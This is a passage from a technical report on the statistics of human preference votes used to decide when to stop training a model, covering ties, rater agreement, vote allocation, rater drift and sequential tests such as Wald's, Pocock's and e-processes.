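Near-ties also occur outside chat. Lee found them in 14% of image comparisons and 41% of pairs of code-writing models. These shares are rough, because Lee included comparisons with as few as ten decisive votes, and a win rate estimated from ten votes has a standard error of 16 percentage points.

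Lee argues that MT-Bench makes differences easier to detect because its prompts produce more consistent preferences. For model pairs that appeared in both sources, the variance in win rates between prompts was about 1.5 times as high in Arena as in MT-Bench. The evidence for a benefit is mixed. At equal numbers of votes, Lee's measure of detectability was higher for MT-Bench, but the table shows no larger margins for MT-Bench and slightly more near-ties.

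The 1.5-fold difference may also overstate the effect of the prompts. Almost every Arena prompt received only one vote per pair of models, so Arena's between-prompt variance includes disagreement among raters. MT-Bench has several votes per prompt, which allows the two to be separated. The total variance, within and between prompts, is 0.102 for Arena and 0.081 for MT-Bench, a ratio of about 1.3.

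A developer could need fewer votes by choosing prompts on which the checkpoints differ more. But the win rate would then apply only to those prompts, and might not match the preferences of people who use the model for other things.

Lee also suggests using a pilot of 30 to 100 votes to estimate the margin and calculate the full sample size. In one example, a 56% win rate in a 50-vote pilot gives a full sample size of 731 votes. But the pilot's standard error is 7 points, which is larger than the 6-point margin. For a stop check, it is safer to set δ in advance to the smallest fall worth acting on.

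### Dividing votes among types of prompt

It might seem possible to save votes by concentrating on the kinds of prompt where the checkpoints differ most. Lee shows when this fails. Divide the prompts into types, such as coding and creative writing. Let wᵢ be the share of type i in the intended use, δᵢ the margin on that type and Nᵢ the number of votes it receives. The information in the votes is roughly proportional to

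Σ Nᵢδᵢ² = Σ (Nᵢ/wᵢ) × wᵢδᵢ²

The developer doesn't know beforehand where the difference lies. In the worst case, all of it lies in the type with the fewest votes relative to its share, meaning the smallest ratio Nᵢ/wᵢ. With B votes in total, that ratio is at most B, and it equals B only if each type gets votes in proportion to its share, Nᵢ = Bwᵢ. By Lee's theorem, no other strategy, even one that reacts to early votes, can do better in the worst case by more than a constant factor. When the signal is spread evenly, votes carry similar information wherever the developer collects them, so moving votes between types doesn't help.

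A second theorem covers the opposite case, in which a few types account for most of the difference. In that case, it helps to screen every type with a small number of votes and use the rest on the most promising types. Lee recommends at least 10 log m screening votes per type, where m is the number of types. For ten types, that is 23 votes each, or 230 in total before the main comparison begins.

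Lee tested this approach by replaying existing votes. The approach brought no average improvement on Arena. On MT-Bench, it raised the average chance of detecting a difference from 6.7% to 8.1%, and most of the benefit came from a few pairs.

Screening for large differences in either direction can also mislead a stop check, because the selected types may not represent the model as a whole. If a checkpoint got much worse at poetry and slightly better at everything else, the screening could select poetry and miss the other changes. To recover the overall win rate, the developer has to collect some votes on every type and weight the results by how often each type is used. Sampling prompts in proportion to their use is simpler and loses little in most cases.

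### Ties between outputs

The formula gives n, the number of decisive votes a check needs. If a share t of all votes are ties and the developer discards them, the check needs n/(1 − t) votes in total.

The obvious alternative, counting each tie as half a win, requires the same total. It shrinks the margin from δ to (1 − t)δ, but it also reduces the variance of each vote by a factor of about 1 − t, because a tie always contributes the same value:

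n_total ≈ (z_α + z_β)² × (1 − t) / [4(1 − t)²δ²] = n / (1 − t)

Lee reports that half-win counting increases the requirement further. Those figures appear to adjust the margin without adjusting the variance.

Forcing raters to choose takes more votes than allowing ties if the raters who would have declared a tie have no preference. Their forced choices are then coin tosses, which shrink the margin without reducing the variance, and the total number of votes needed rises to n/(1 − t)². For a decisive margin of 0.05 and a tie rate t of 35%, the developer needs about 950 votes if raters can declare ties and about 1,460 if they can't. Forcing a choice could still help if those raters have a slight preference.

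Tie rates vary considerably. Lee found a median of 11% across Arena pairs with plenty of votes, and 21% among near-ties. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* that ties make up about 30–40% of votes in three Arena datasets, covering text, web search and images.

The two studies also disagree about what ties indicate. In Lee's data, closely matched models tied more often. Tang and colleagues found almost no relationship between ties and the difference in two models' ratings. In their data, ties were about 1.4 times as likely as other outcomes to come from the easiest prompts, and the same was true of the most objective prompts. Ignoring ties when updating the ratings improved predictions of later votes by 0.5% to 3% on average, in relative terms. This supports discarding ties when deciding which checkpoint is better.

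The tie rate still matters for deciding how harmful a fall is. If the new checkpoint wins 45% of decisive votes and there are no ties, the older checkpoint leads by 10 percentage points. If 35% of all votes are ties, it leads by only 6.5 points.

### Should the developer have to prove a fall, or rule one out?

So far, the run has continued unless the votes showed a fall. A developer can reverse this rule and continue only if the votes rule out a fall larger than a set margin, m. Statisticians call the second approach a non-inferiority test. With a one-sided 5% test, the two rules are:

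- **Stop if a fall is shown:** stop when the measured win rate is more than 1.645 standard errors below 50%.
- **Continue if a large fall is ruled out:** continue when the measured win rate is more than 1.645 standard errors above 50% − m.

The rules behave very differently when a check has too few votes. This table shows the chance that training continues when m is 0.05.

| Votes | True win rate | Continues under "stop if a fall is shown" | Continues under "continue if a large fall is ruled out" |
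|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 96% | 24% |
| 100 | 45% | 76% | 4% |
| 618 | 50% | 95% | 80% |
| 618 | 45% | 20% | 5% |

With 100 votes, the first rule lets about three-quarters of the deteriorating runs continue, and the second stops about three-quarters of runs whose quality hasn't changed. With 618 votes, both rules work reasonably well. They still disagree when the current checkpoint wins between 289 and 298 comparisons, because those results neither show a fall nor rule out one as large as the 0.05 margin.

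*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) shows the same contrast for replacing a deployed model. In its worked example, the new model scores 0.20 lower than the old one, the developer will tolerate a drop of up to 0.05, and the standard error is 0.10. A rule that releases the new model unless the test detects harm would release it 56% of the time, compared with less than 0.1% under the non-inferiority rule.

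They then simulated a model with 32 separate areas of performance, one of which had fallen slightly too far. With 512 observations per area, the model passed the first rule and was released in 99.7% of trials, compared with 2.6% under the second. The fall exceeded the limit by only 0.002, so this is a demanding test of the rules, not an example of serious harm.

The second rule can reject improvements when the sample is small. Zhang, Wu and Qian also trained small networks to recognize handwritten digits and tested them with 35 to 37 examples of each digit. Their procedure kept the old network every time, even in a set of runs where the proposed replacements had higher average accuracy. A developer who applied the same standard to a small human check would rarely continue training past the first check.

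The number of votes a non-inferiority test needs depends on the checkpoint's true win rate. With m at 0.05, an unchanged checkpoint needs 618 votes for an 80% chance of continuing. One that has improved to 52.5% needs only about 275, and one that has slipped to 47.5% needs about 2,500. The rule therefore needs the fewest votes while training is clearly helping and the most near the peak.

Small declines that each check tolerates can also add up if every checkpoint is compared only with the one immediately before it. If ten checkpoints in a row each won 48% of comparisons with their predecessor, the last would win only about 31% of comparisons with the starting checkpoint, under the Bradley–Terry model. Comparing each checkpoint with the best earlier one reveals this slow decline.

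During a run, requiring proof of a fall before stopping is usually better if the check has enough votes, because the developer can still return to a saved checkpoint. Before releasing a checkpoint or using it to start another round of training, the developer has more reason to require evidence that it hasn't become materially worse. If the votes can't provide that evidence, the earlier checkpoint is safer to use.

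## How much does disagreement among raters add?

Two raters shown the same pair of outputs usually agree between 60% and 75% of the time. This disagreement can double or triple the number of votes a check needs, compared with raters who never make mistakes. But a preference margin estimated from individual votes already includes this noise, so a developer shouldn't count it again. Collecting one vote per prompt is usually best, and using a few dozen raters is much safer than using a handful.

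### Measured agreement rates

Raters who chose at random would agree 50% of the time, so an agreement rate of 65% is closer to chance than to perfect agreement.

Labelers working for Stiennon and colleagues agreed with one another on 72% of comparisons in the training data. When the researchers did the task themselves, they agreed on about 80% of pairs in which one summary came from a supervised model and the other from a person, but on only about 65% of pairs in which both came from the same model trained with reinforcement learning. Their agreement rose to about 95% when they discussed the comparisons, although discussion can produce agreement without making anyone more accurate.

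In the earlier PPO experiment on general instructions, a single crowdworker matched the majority vote of three others 66% of the time. A majority is more reliable than one person, so two crowdworkers probably agreed with each other less often, perhaps 62% of the time under the noise model below.

More recent agreement rates are similar, even among experts. In *GDPval* (2025), a test of models on professional work, experts agreed 71% of the time, although they spent over an hour on each comparison on average. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) collected three expert votes on each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of pairs. Agreement was higher on law and science than on the arts and daily life. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people judging which of two arguments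 was more persuasive agreed only 56% of the time.

Neighboring checkpoints often produce similar outputs, which raters find hardest to agree on. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) found higher agreement when the researchers compared only the most distinct systems, but not when they compared only the best ones. For planning a stop check, it is therefore more cautious to assume 65% agreement than 72%.

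Low agreement and a small preference margin don't imply each other. Two samples from the same model have an expected margin of zero, yet the researchers agreed on about 65% of such pairs. They could often see which summary was better, but neither side of the comparison won more often overall.

### A simple noise model

Suppose that every pair has a better output and that each rater independently picks the worse one with probability e. Two raters agree if both are right or both are wrong:

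a = (1 − e)² + e²

which rearranges to

2a − 1 = (1 − 2e)²

Now suppose the current checkpoint really has the better output on a share 0.5 − δ₀ of prompts. It wins a vote when its output is better and the rater is right, or when its output is worse and the rater is wrong:

win rate = (0.5 − δ₀)(1 − e) + (0.5 + δ₀)e = 0.5 − (1 − 2e)δ₀

The errors shrink the margin from δ₀ to (1 − 2e)δ₀, which multiplies its square by 2a − 1. The number of votes needed is inversely proportional to the square of the margin, so it grows by a factor of 1/(2a − 1).

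The table applies this to an error-free margin of 0.05, which takes 618 votes to detect with a one-sided 5% test and 80% power.

| Agreement rate | Error rate per vote | Margin in the votes | Multiplier | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.050 | 1.0 | 618 |
| 80% | 11% | 0.039 | 1.7 | 1,030 |
| 72% | 17% | 0.033 | 2.3 | 1,405 |
| 65% | 23% | 0.027 | 3.3 | 2,060 |
| 56% | 33% | 0.017 | 8.3 | 5,150 |

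Raising agreement from 65% to 72% would cut the number of votes by about a third, so clearer instructions and rater training can be worth paying for. Screening out careless raters also helps. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026), 5 of the 53 people in the text condition failed a test that asked them to compare a coherent response with a nonsensical one. If a tenth of all votes were random, the margin would shrink by a tenth and the check would need about 23% more votes. A single test misses many careless raters, because someone who chooses at random has about an even chance of passing it.

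The constant error rate is a favorable assumption. Suppose instead that raters always judge half the pairs correctly and can only guess on the other half. They then agree 75% of the time, and the formula gives a multiplier of 2. But if the checkpoint's true win rate is the same on both halves, the guesses cut the overall margin in half, so the check needs four times as many votes as it would if raters made no errors.

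### When not to apply the multiplier

The sample-size formula already includes rater noise if its margin comes from individual votes. If raters choose the current checkpoint in 45% of single votes, the margin is 0.05 and the check needs 618 votes, whatever the agreement rate. Multiplying that by 2.3 would count the same errors twice. The margins Lee measured in Chatbot Arena come from individual votes, so they already include the noise, as do those in the earlier example of a run past its peak, which began with a 70% win rate among raters.

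The multiplier is useful when the margin comes from a less noisy source, such as a gold reward model that always picks the same winner. It can also help when the developer changes raters. If researchers with 80% agreement measured the margin and crowdworkers with 65% agreement will do the check, it needs twice as many votes, because the ratio of the two multipliers is 0.6/0.3. This assumes both groups judge by the same standard and differ only in how often they make mistakes.

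The model also assumes that one output in each pair is better, which may be false for close pairs. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that people may prefer different answers to an open-ended question even when the answers have similar average ratings. If two answers are equally good, picking either one isn't an error.

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) distinguishes noise, such as lapses of attention or unclear instructions, from disagreement that reflects people's beliefs and experiences. In the second case, the developer wants to know the share of votes. Suppose that on every prompt, 55% of users prefer the older checkpoint's answer because it is shorter. The current checkpoint's win rate is then 45%, which accurately describes users' preferences. Taking the majority view on each prompt would reduce the win rate to zero. A correction for rater error would also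 exaggerate users' preference for the older checkpoint, because no rater made a mistake.

### Telling noise from taste

Asking the same person twice is the most direct test of a rater's consistency. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They chose the same response 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had first called one response much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

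Differences in taste between people can't explain these changes, because each person's choices were compared only with their own. The sample is small, with a standard error of at least 5 percentage points. The researchers selected pairs that differed substantially, so people might be even less consistent when comparing neighboring checkpoints.

A developer can run the same test on a small set of pairs and also show those pairs to other raters. If raters agree with one another about as often as they repeat their own choices, most of the disagreement is noise. If they repeat their own choices much more often than they agree with one another, differences in taste probably matter.

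*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) treats inconsistent answers to repeated questions as a sign that a rater has no real preference and is answering only because the task requires it. It recommends excluding or downweighting such answers, while keeping disagreement that reflects genuine preferences. When comparisons are used to decide whether to stop training, allowing ties lets raters say directly that they have no preference.

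*TASTE* (2026), a study of AI-generated graphic design, uses another test that doesn't require repeat votes. The test counts majority cycles, in which most raters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Cycles should be rarer than under random ranking if raters share a weak order of preference and make random errors, and more common if they belong to groups with conflicting tastes. A developer could try this with outputs from three checkpoints, but would need many prompts to tell whether the rate is unusually high or low, because three raters who rank three outputs at random produce a cycle only about 5.6% of the time.

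### More raters per prompt, or more prompts?

With a fixed number of votes, a developer can collect several on each prompt or use each vote on a new prompt. A second vote on the same prompt is partly redundant, because it depends on the same two outputs. If the overall win rate is near 50%, the correlation between two votes on one prompt is

ρ = 2a − 1

At 72% agreement, this is 0.44. Statisticians measure the cost of such overlap with the design effect. For m votes in each group, it is

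design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Dividing the total number of votes by the design effect gives the number of independent votes that would be equally informative. With three votes per prompt, the design effect is 1.88, so each prompt's three votes are as informative as about 1.6 independent votes.

The next table shows what this means for detecting a margin of 0.05 in the votes at 72% agreement.

| Votes per prompt | Design effect | Total votes | Prompts |
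|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 618 | 618 |
| 2 | 1.44 | 890 | 445 |
| 3 | 1.88 | 1,162 | 387 |
| 5 | 2.76 | 1,706 | 341 |

Collecting three votes per prompt reduces the number of prompts needed by more than a third but nearly doubles the number of votes. Since votes are usually the expensive part, one per prompt is the better choice.

Taking the majority of three votes gives almost the same result. Under the noise model, an individual error rate of 16.8% falls to

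3e² − 2e³ ≈ 7.5%

The margin grows by a factor of about 1.28, so each prompt provides 1.28² ≈ 1.6 times as much information for three times as many votes. Results from Stiennon and colleagues provide a rough check of the noise model. When they took the most common label from three labelers, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%, compared with the 78% the model predicts.

A stop check doesn't need a reliable verdict on each prompt, because random errors on different prompts tend to cancel out in the overall win rate. Broukhim and colleagues appear to recommend many more raters, but their figures describe how reliably people can score a particular response. In their study, one person's ratings of text had a reliability of 0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and averaging about nine people raised this to 0.74.

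Repeat votes are still useful when suitable prompts are scarce or when the developer wants to measure agreement. Measuring agreement requires only a small overlap between labelers' questions. Stiennon and colleagues drew 10–20% of each labeler's questions from a shared pool.

### Why published advice differs

The strongest experimental support for one vote per item comes from machine translation. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, had three professional translators mark errors in every system's translation of each of 181 documents. They simulated smaller studies by drawing subsets of these ratings and measured how often one study reproduced every significant difference found in another. One rating on each of n documents consistently gave more stable results than two ratings on each of n/2 documents.

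Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, reached a different conclusion for some metrics. They fitted simulations to real ratings of offensive and toxic text, then compared two artificial models, one that matched the human ratings and one with added errors. With a fixed total number of ratings, collecting more ratings per item worked better than rating more items for mean absolute error (the average distance between a model's rating of an item and the human average) and earth mover's distance (which compares the full spread of ratings). Rating more items worked better for Wins, which counts the items on which one model comes closer than the other to the human average.

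These experiments treated every rating as if it came from a different person, but Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) tracked the same raters across items in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. In one of their datasets, the same 123 people rated all 350 conversations. With 5,000 ratings, tracking raters raised the p-value for a difference in accuracy from 0.019 to 0.045, so the evidence that the difference was real became weaker. In a dataset of online comments, where the same people rated batches of 20, the smallest number of ratings that gave a significant result for accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500.

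Tracking raters also increased the best number of ratings per item for mean absolute error, from 40 to 100 for the conversations and from 9 to 20 for the comments. For accuracy, the best number was 40 for the conversations but only one for the comments. For wins, it was 100 for the conversations and 4 for the comments, so Homan and colleagues' finding that more items are better for this metric doesn't always hold.

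Much of the disagreement between the studies comes from what they measure. Homan and colleagues and Pandita and colleagues test how closely a model reproduces people's ratings of each item, so they need a good estimate of the ratings for each one. Mean absolute error counts both an overestimate on one item and an underestimate on another as errors, and adding items doesn't remove them. Riley and colleagues compare average quality across many documents, as a stop check does, so errors in opposite directions can cancel.

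Their advice therefore fits a stop check better, although they warn that it may not apply to less experienced raters. They also had only three ratings per item and used scores instead of head-to-head votes. For ordinary votes, the design effect supports the same choice, as long as new prompts are cheap.

Riley and colleagues also recommend having the same person judge every system's output for a given document. In their English–German data, this approximately doubled stability compared with unrestricted assignment. When two checkpoints are compared directly, this happens automatically because one rater sees both outputs. If a developer instead compares each of two checkpoints with a fixed baseline, the same rater should judge both comparisons for a given prompt.

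### Few raters put a floor under the error

Votes from the same rater can also be correlated. For example, if a rater prefers longer answers and a later checkpoint writes longer ones, that rater's votes will favor the later checkpoint on many prompts.

Suppose R raters each cast an equal share of n votes, every vote is on a new prompt, and ρ is now the correlation between votes from the same rater. The design effect gives a standard error of

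SE = √( [1 + (n/R − 1)ρ] / (4n) )

As n grows, this approaches

SE = ½√(ρ/R)

Adding raters lowers this floor, which the standard error can't go below however many votes the same raters cast. If ρ is 0.05, the floor for ten raters is 3.5 percentage points. Detecting a margin of 0.05 with the usual one-sided test requires a standard error of about 2 points, so ten raters are too few, even with unlimited votes.

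The correlation ρ is easier to interpret as a difference between raters. If each rater voted on an unlimited number of prompts, their personal win rates for the current checkpoint would have a standard deviation of ½√ρ, which is 5 percentage points when ρ is 0.01 and about 11 when ρ is 0.05.

If n₀ is the number of independent votes needed, the number needed from R raters is

n = n₀(1 − ρ) / (1 − n₀ρ/R)

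For a margin of 0.05, n₀ is 618 and the totals are:

| Raters | Votes if ρ = 0.01 | Votes if ρ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,602 | Not possible |
| 20 | 886 | Not possible |
| 50 | 698 | 1,538 |
| 100 | 652 | 850 |

A smaller margin also requires more raters, because the minimum number of raters, n₀ρ, grows with the inverse square of the margin. With ρ at 0.01, the minimum is 7 raters for a margin of 0.05 and 39 for a margin of 0.02. A developer would need more than that to keep the number of votes reasonable.

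Lee's sensitivity table uses the same formula with R = 1, which treats all the votes as a single correlated group, as if one person had cast them. The table below gives Lee's results for a two-sided 5% test with 90% power and adds the result for the same margin with 50 raters.

| Correlation ρ | Median Arena pair, one group | Margin of 0.05, one group | Margin of 0.05, 50 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
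| 0 | 26 | 1,051 | 1,051 |
| 0.0001 | 26 | 1,174 | 1,053 |
| 0.001 | 26 | Not possible | 1,072 |
| 0.01 | 34 | Not possible | 1,317 |

With 50 raters, a correlation of 0.01 increases the number of votes needed for a close comparison by about 25%. Assuming that all the votes come from a single group makes the increase look much larger.

Lee also tested for correlation between Arena votes on the same prompt and found almost no effect on the standard errors. We can infer little about ordinary human checks from this test, because so few Arena prompts had more than one vote. Lee also didn't group votes by rater, so the test can't show whether a few frequent voters had a disproportionate influence.

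A developer can estimate the correlation by recording who cast each vote. Suppose each rater casts 60 votes. Chance alone would give their personal win rates a standard deviation of about 6.5 points. If the actual standard deviation is 8 points, the part due to differences between raters is

√(8² − 6.5²) ≈ 4.7 points

which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.009. This estimate is imprecise with a small pool, so it helps to combine data from several checks.

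The calculation also assumes that raters share the work equally. If one of 20 raters casts half the votes and the others split the rest, the floor is about the same as with four equally active raters. Limiting votes per rater prevents this. Riley and colleagues also recommend equal workloads, although their evidence is mixed. Equal workloads gave more stable rankings in their English–German data, but highly unequal ones did better in English–Chinese.

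Using the same small pool of raters for every check makes the checks more comparable, but any unusual preference in the pool can push all the results in the same direction.

### Rater drift during a long run

Raters' standards can change over time as new people join the pool and experienced raters become stricter or start to notice different faults. Stiennon and colleagues call this labeler drift and warn that it could make a model appear to gain or lose favor.

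Drift is most serious when a developer compares win rates from different dates. If the win rate against the starting model falls from 70% to 65% between two checks, either the model or the raters may have changed. In a direct comparison, the same people judge both checkpoints at the same time, so if they have become stricter overall, that affects both. Drift can still change the result if the checkpoints differ in a quality that raters now value differently, such as length.

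Broukhim and colleagues found no change in average ratings over a session of 20 comparisons, even though people worked faster as they went. This is somewhat reassuring about fatigue within a session, but it doesn't show that standards stay constant over weeks.

Stiennon and colleagues checked for longer-term changes in their labelers by including a fixed control comparison in most batches. Labelers compared summaries from the same supervised model with human-written ones. Because neither source changed, a lasting shift in how often labelers preferred the model's summaries would have pointed to a change in the labelers. That rate stayed relatively constant, within the noise.

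A small control can detect only a large change. With 100 control votes in each of two checks and a win rate near 50%, the difference between the two rates has a standard error of about 7 points, so the rate would have to move by about 14 points to be significant at the 5% level. Showing the same pairs each time removes the variation between prompts. At 72% agreement, this reduces the required change to about 10 points, provided that different raters see the pairs or the original raters no longer remember them. Combining checks to get 500 new control pairs from each half of a run would make a change of about 6 points significant.

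If the control rate changes, subtracting that change from the main result is risky, because raters may have changed their views about something that matters more in one comparison than in the other. It is better to have the current raters rejudge the outputs from the earlier check. If the verdict on those outputs has changed too, the developer shouldn't treat the difference between the two checks as evidence that the model has become worse.

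## What happens to the error rates when checks are repeated?

A 5% chance of a false stop applies to one test on a number of votes fixed in advance. Because votes arrive one at a time, the developer may be tempted to look at the tally early and stop as soon as it looks bad. The developer also repeats the check on successive checkpoints during a run, with new votes each time. Both kinds of repetition raise the chance of a false stop, but they need different corrections because only early looks within a check reuse the same votes.

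### Looking early within one check

Suppose a developer plans a check of 618 votes, tests the tally five times at equal intervals, and stops the training run at the first significant result. Each test adds another chance of mistaking random variation for a real decline. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, gives the error rates for a two-sided 5% test repeated at equal intervals on accumulating data.

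| Number of looks | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

Five tests on separate data would give an error rate of 23%. The rate here is lower because each look includes all the earlier votes, so the results tend to agree. For the one-sided test of a stop check, the rate is about 13% after five looks and 18% after ten. *Always Valid Inference* (2015), a paper on website experiments, points out that the error rate approaches 100% if sampling can go on forever.

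Pocock's figures are for normally distributed measurements. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe, who published the original calculations in 1969, also covered yes-or-no outcomes. The error rate rises less for these outcomes if testing begins with the first observation. *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation* gives error rates of 5.5% after 10 yes-or-no observations, 17.1% after 50 and 22.7% after 100, compared with 19.4%, 32.0% and 37.4% for normal data. A simulation of the yes-or-no case in Statistics in Seattle's *Weekend at Bernoulli’s* (2014) gave almost the same results at 50 and 100 observations.

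The difference arises because the results of a few votes are rarely significant. Even five votes in a row for the same checkpoint aren't enough in a two-sided 5% test. A developer who looks only after batches of 50 or 100 votes loses most of this protection, so Pocock's figures are the better guide for a human check.

### Wald's sequential test

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test allows a check after every vote. It compares how well the tally fits a true win rate of 45% for the current checkpoint with how well it fits 50%. A vote for the older checkpoint is 0.55/0.50 = 1.1 times as probable if the win rate is 45% as if it is 50%, and a vote for the current checkpoint is 0.45/0.50 = 0.9 times as probable. The product of these factors over all the votes is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much better a fall to 45% explains the tally than no change does.

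If α is the acceptable chance of a false stop and β the acceptable chance of a missed fall, the rule is:

- Stop the run when the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α = 0.80/0.05 = 16.
- End the check and continue training when the ratio drops to β/(1 − α) = 0.20/0.95 ≈ 0.21.
- Otherwise, collect another vote.

The next table follows one possible check.

| Votes so far | Votes for the current checkpoint | Likelihood ratio | Decision |
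|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 45 | 1.65 | Collect more votes |
| 300 | 132 | 8.2 | Collect more votes |
| 360 | 157 | 16.6 | Stop the run |

The developer can run the check by tracking the older checkpoint's lead, without multiplying anything. After n votes, the developer stops the run if the lead is at least 27.6 + n/20 votes, and continues training if it is no more than n/20 − 15.5. Stopping at 360 votes requires a lead of 46, which is the older checkpoint's lead in the table. If the votes are tied after about 310, the check ends and training continues.

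By Wald's approximations, the check takes about 270 votes on average if quality hasn't changed and 380 if the win rate has fallen to 45%, compared with 618 for the fixed test with the same error rates. If the current checkpoint has improved enough to win 52.5% of votes, the average is about 155. Most of the votes saved come from checkpoints that are no worse than the last, since these account for most checks in a healthy run.

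*Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* says that manufacturers used the test for quality control during the Second World War, but that it never became common in medical trials. It suggests that this may be because the test continues forever when the truth lies between the two hypotheses. If votes are independent, however, the test always ends eventually. At a true win rate of 47.5%, halfway between the hypotheses, it takes about 430 votes on average. But there is no maximum, and some checks will run well past 618 votes, so a developer with a fixed budget needs to set a limit and decide what to do on reaching it.

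The calculation also assumes that early votes resemble later ones. The fastest raters supply most of the early votes, so a check that ends early mainly reflects their preferences, which may differ from those of the other raters. Randomizing the prompt order and limiting each rater's votes per batch reduce this problem.

### Planning a few looks in advance

Raters often work in batches, so testing after every vote is impractical. A group-sequential design instead uses a few planned checks, each with a stricter threshold than a single test would need, so that the total chance of a false positive is still 5%.

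Pocock's method uses the same threshold at every look. For a two-sided test, the significance level at each look is 1.58% with five looks and 1.06% with ten. O'Brien and Fleming's thresholds are very strict at first and end close to the ordinary one. *Interim Analysis* (DeMets and Lan, 1994) gives the boundaries for five looks, in standard errors, as 2.41 at every look for Pocock and 2.04 × √(5/k) at look k for O'Brien and Fleming. For a one-sided 5% test, the constants are about 2.12 and 1.75. This table converts them into win rates for a check of 620 votes.

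| Votes so far | Unadjusted 5% test | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 | 42.6% | 40.5% | 32.4% |
| 248 | 44.8% | 43.3% | 41.2% |
| 372 | 45.7% | 44.5% | 44.1% |
| 496 | 46.3% | 45.2% | 45.6% |
| 620 | 46.7% | 45.7% | 46.5% |

The developer stops the run if the current checkpoint's win rate is at or below the figure for that look. Under the O'Brien–Fleming rule, this means stopping at any look where the older checkpoint leads by at least 44 votes.

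Pocock's boundary catches a collapse sooner, but its stricter final threshold raises the maximum sample needed for 80% power to nearly 800 votes, about a quarter more than a single test needs. The O'Brien–Fleming boundary adds very little to the maximum sample, raising it from 500 to between 502 and 519 in one set of designs in *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing*. O'Brien–Fleming is the better choice for a check designed to catch a moderate fall, because either rule will rarely detect one at the first look.

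DeMets and Lan describe a heart-attack trial that used the O'Brien–Fleming boundary and ended almost a year early. At the sixth of seven planned analyses, the test statistic was 2.82, above the boundary of 2.23. The method assumes equal amounts of new data between analyses, but the monitoring board met on dates set by the calendar, so the amounts varied.

This led Lan and DeMets to develop the alpha-spending function, which sets how much of the 5% a tester may have used after any fraction t of the planned data. A version that resembles Pocock's boundary is

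α(t) = 0.05 × log[1 + (e − 1)t]

Halfway through the test, a Pocock-type error-spending function has used 3.1 of the 5 percentage points allowed for false positives, compared with 0.6 for an O'Brien–Fleming-type function. The tester has to choose the function in advance, but not the number or timing of the checks, which is useful because human votes often arrive unevenly. A tester who deliberately timed the checks to exploit the results could still roughly double the error rate.

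With all of these boundaries, a check ends early only if it detects a fall. If quality hasn't changed, 95% of checks run to the last vote. To save votes when quality isn't falling, the developer needs another boundary that ends a check when it is unlikely to detect a fall, and has to include that boundary in the power calculation. *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* found that an improvised rule of this kind left power well below its target of 80%.

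### Tests that stay valid whenever the developer stops

Wald's test and group-sequential designs both depend on a stopping plan. An e-process doesn't. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, explain it as the wealth of an imaginary gambler. The gambler starts with one unit and stakes a fixed fraction λ of the current wealth on each vote. Here, the gambler bets on the older checkpoint:

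- After a vote for the older checkpoint, multiply the wealth by 1 + λ.
- After a vote for the current checkpoint, multiply the wealth by 1 − λ.

If the true win rate is 50%, the bets are fair and the expected wealth stays at 1. If the current checkpoint is better, the bets are unfavorable. In either case, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α (Ville's inequality). The developer can therefore check the results after every vote, stop collecting votes for any reason, or buy more after an inconclusive result. If the developer stops the training run only when the wealth reaches 20, the chance of a false stop is at most 5%.

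With λ = 0.1, the factors are 1.1 and 0.9, as in Wald's test for a fall to 45%. The check that ended at 360 votes would have a wealth of only 16.6 by then, so it would have to continue. At a true win rate of 45%, the wealth takes about 600 votes on average to reach 20. A limit of 618 votes gives about 65% power, and 80% power requires a limit of about 880.

*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) found a similar loss of power in simulated education experiments. An e-process detected an effect in 21% of studies by 200 pupils per group and in 48% by 400. Fixed tests planned for those sample sizes had power of 52% and 81%. The e-process is worth this loss of power if the developer can't say in advance when the check will end. Otherwise, a group-sequential design usually needs fewer votes.

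The choice of λ also matters. With λ = 0.1, the wealth tends to shrink if the true win rate is 48%, because the bets are too large for such a small fall. Khosravi and Huo average the wealth of five gamblers whose stakes range from 3% to 50%. This makes the method sensitive to falls of different sizes, but the evidence is weaker than the best stake alone would give.

The same idea gives a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that the developer can update after every vote. *CELEUS* (2026), a method for evaluating language models, builds one by running a separate e-process against each possible value and keeping the values for which the e-process's wealth has never reached the limit. With 95% probability, every interval in the series contains the true value. An ordinary 95% interval has no such guarantee if the developer keeps recalculating it and stops when it looks decisive.

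Khosravi and Huo simulated six equally accurate models answering 2,000 questions and inspected the ranking 200 times. With ordinary methods, 30% to 51% of runs produced at least one false statement about the ranking, depending on the test, compared with only 1.6% with e-processes. The ordinary methods had error rates below 4% when the researchers looked once, so the repeated looks caused the increase.

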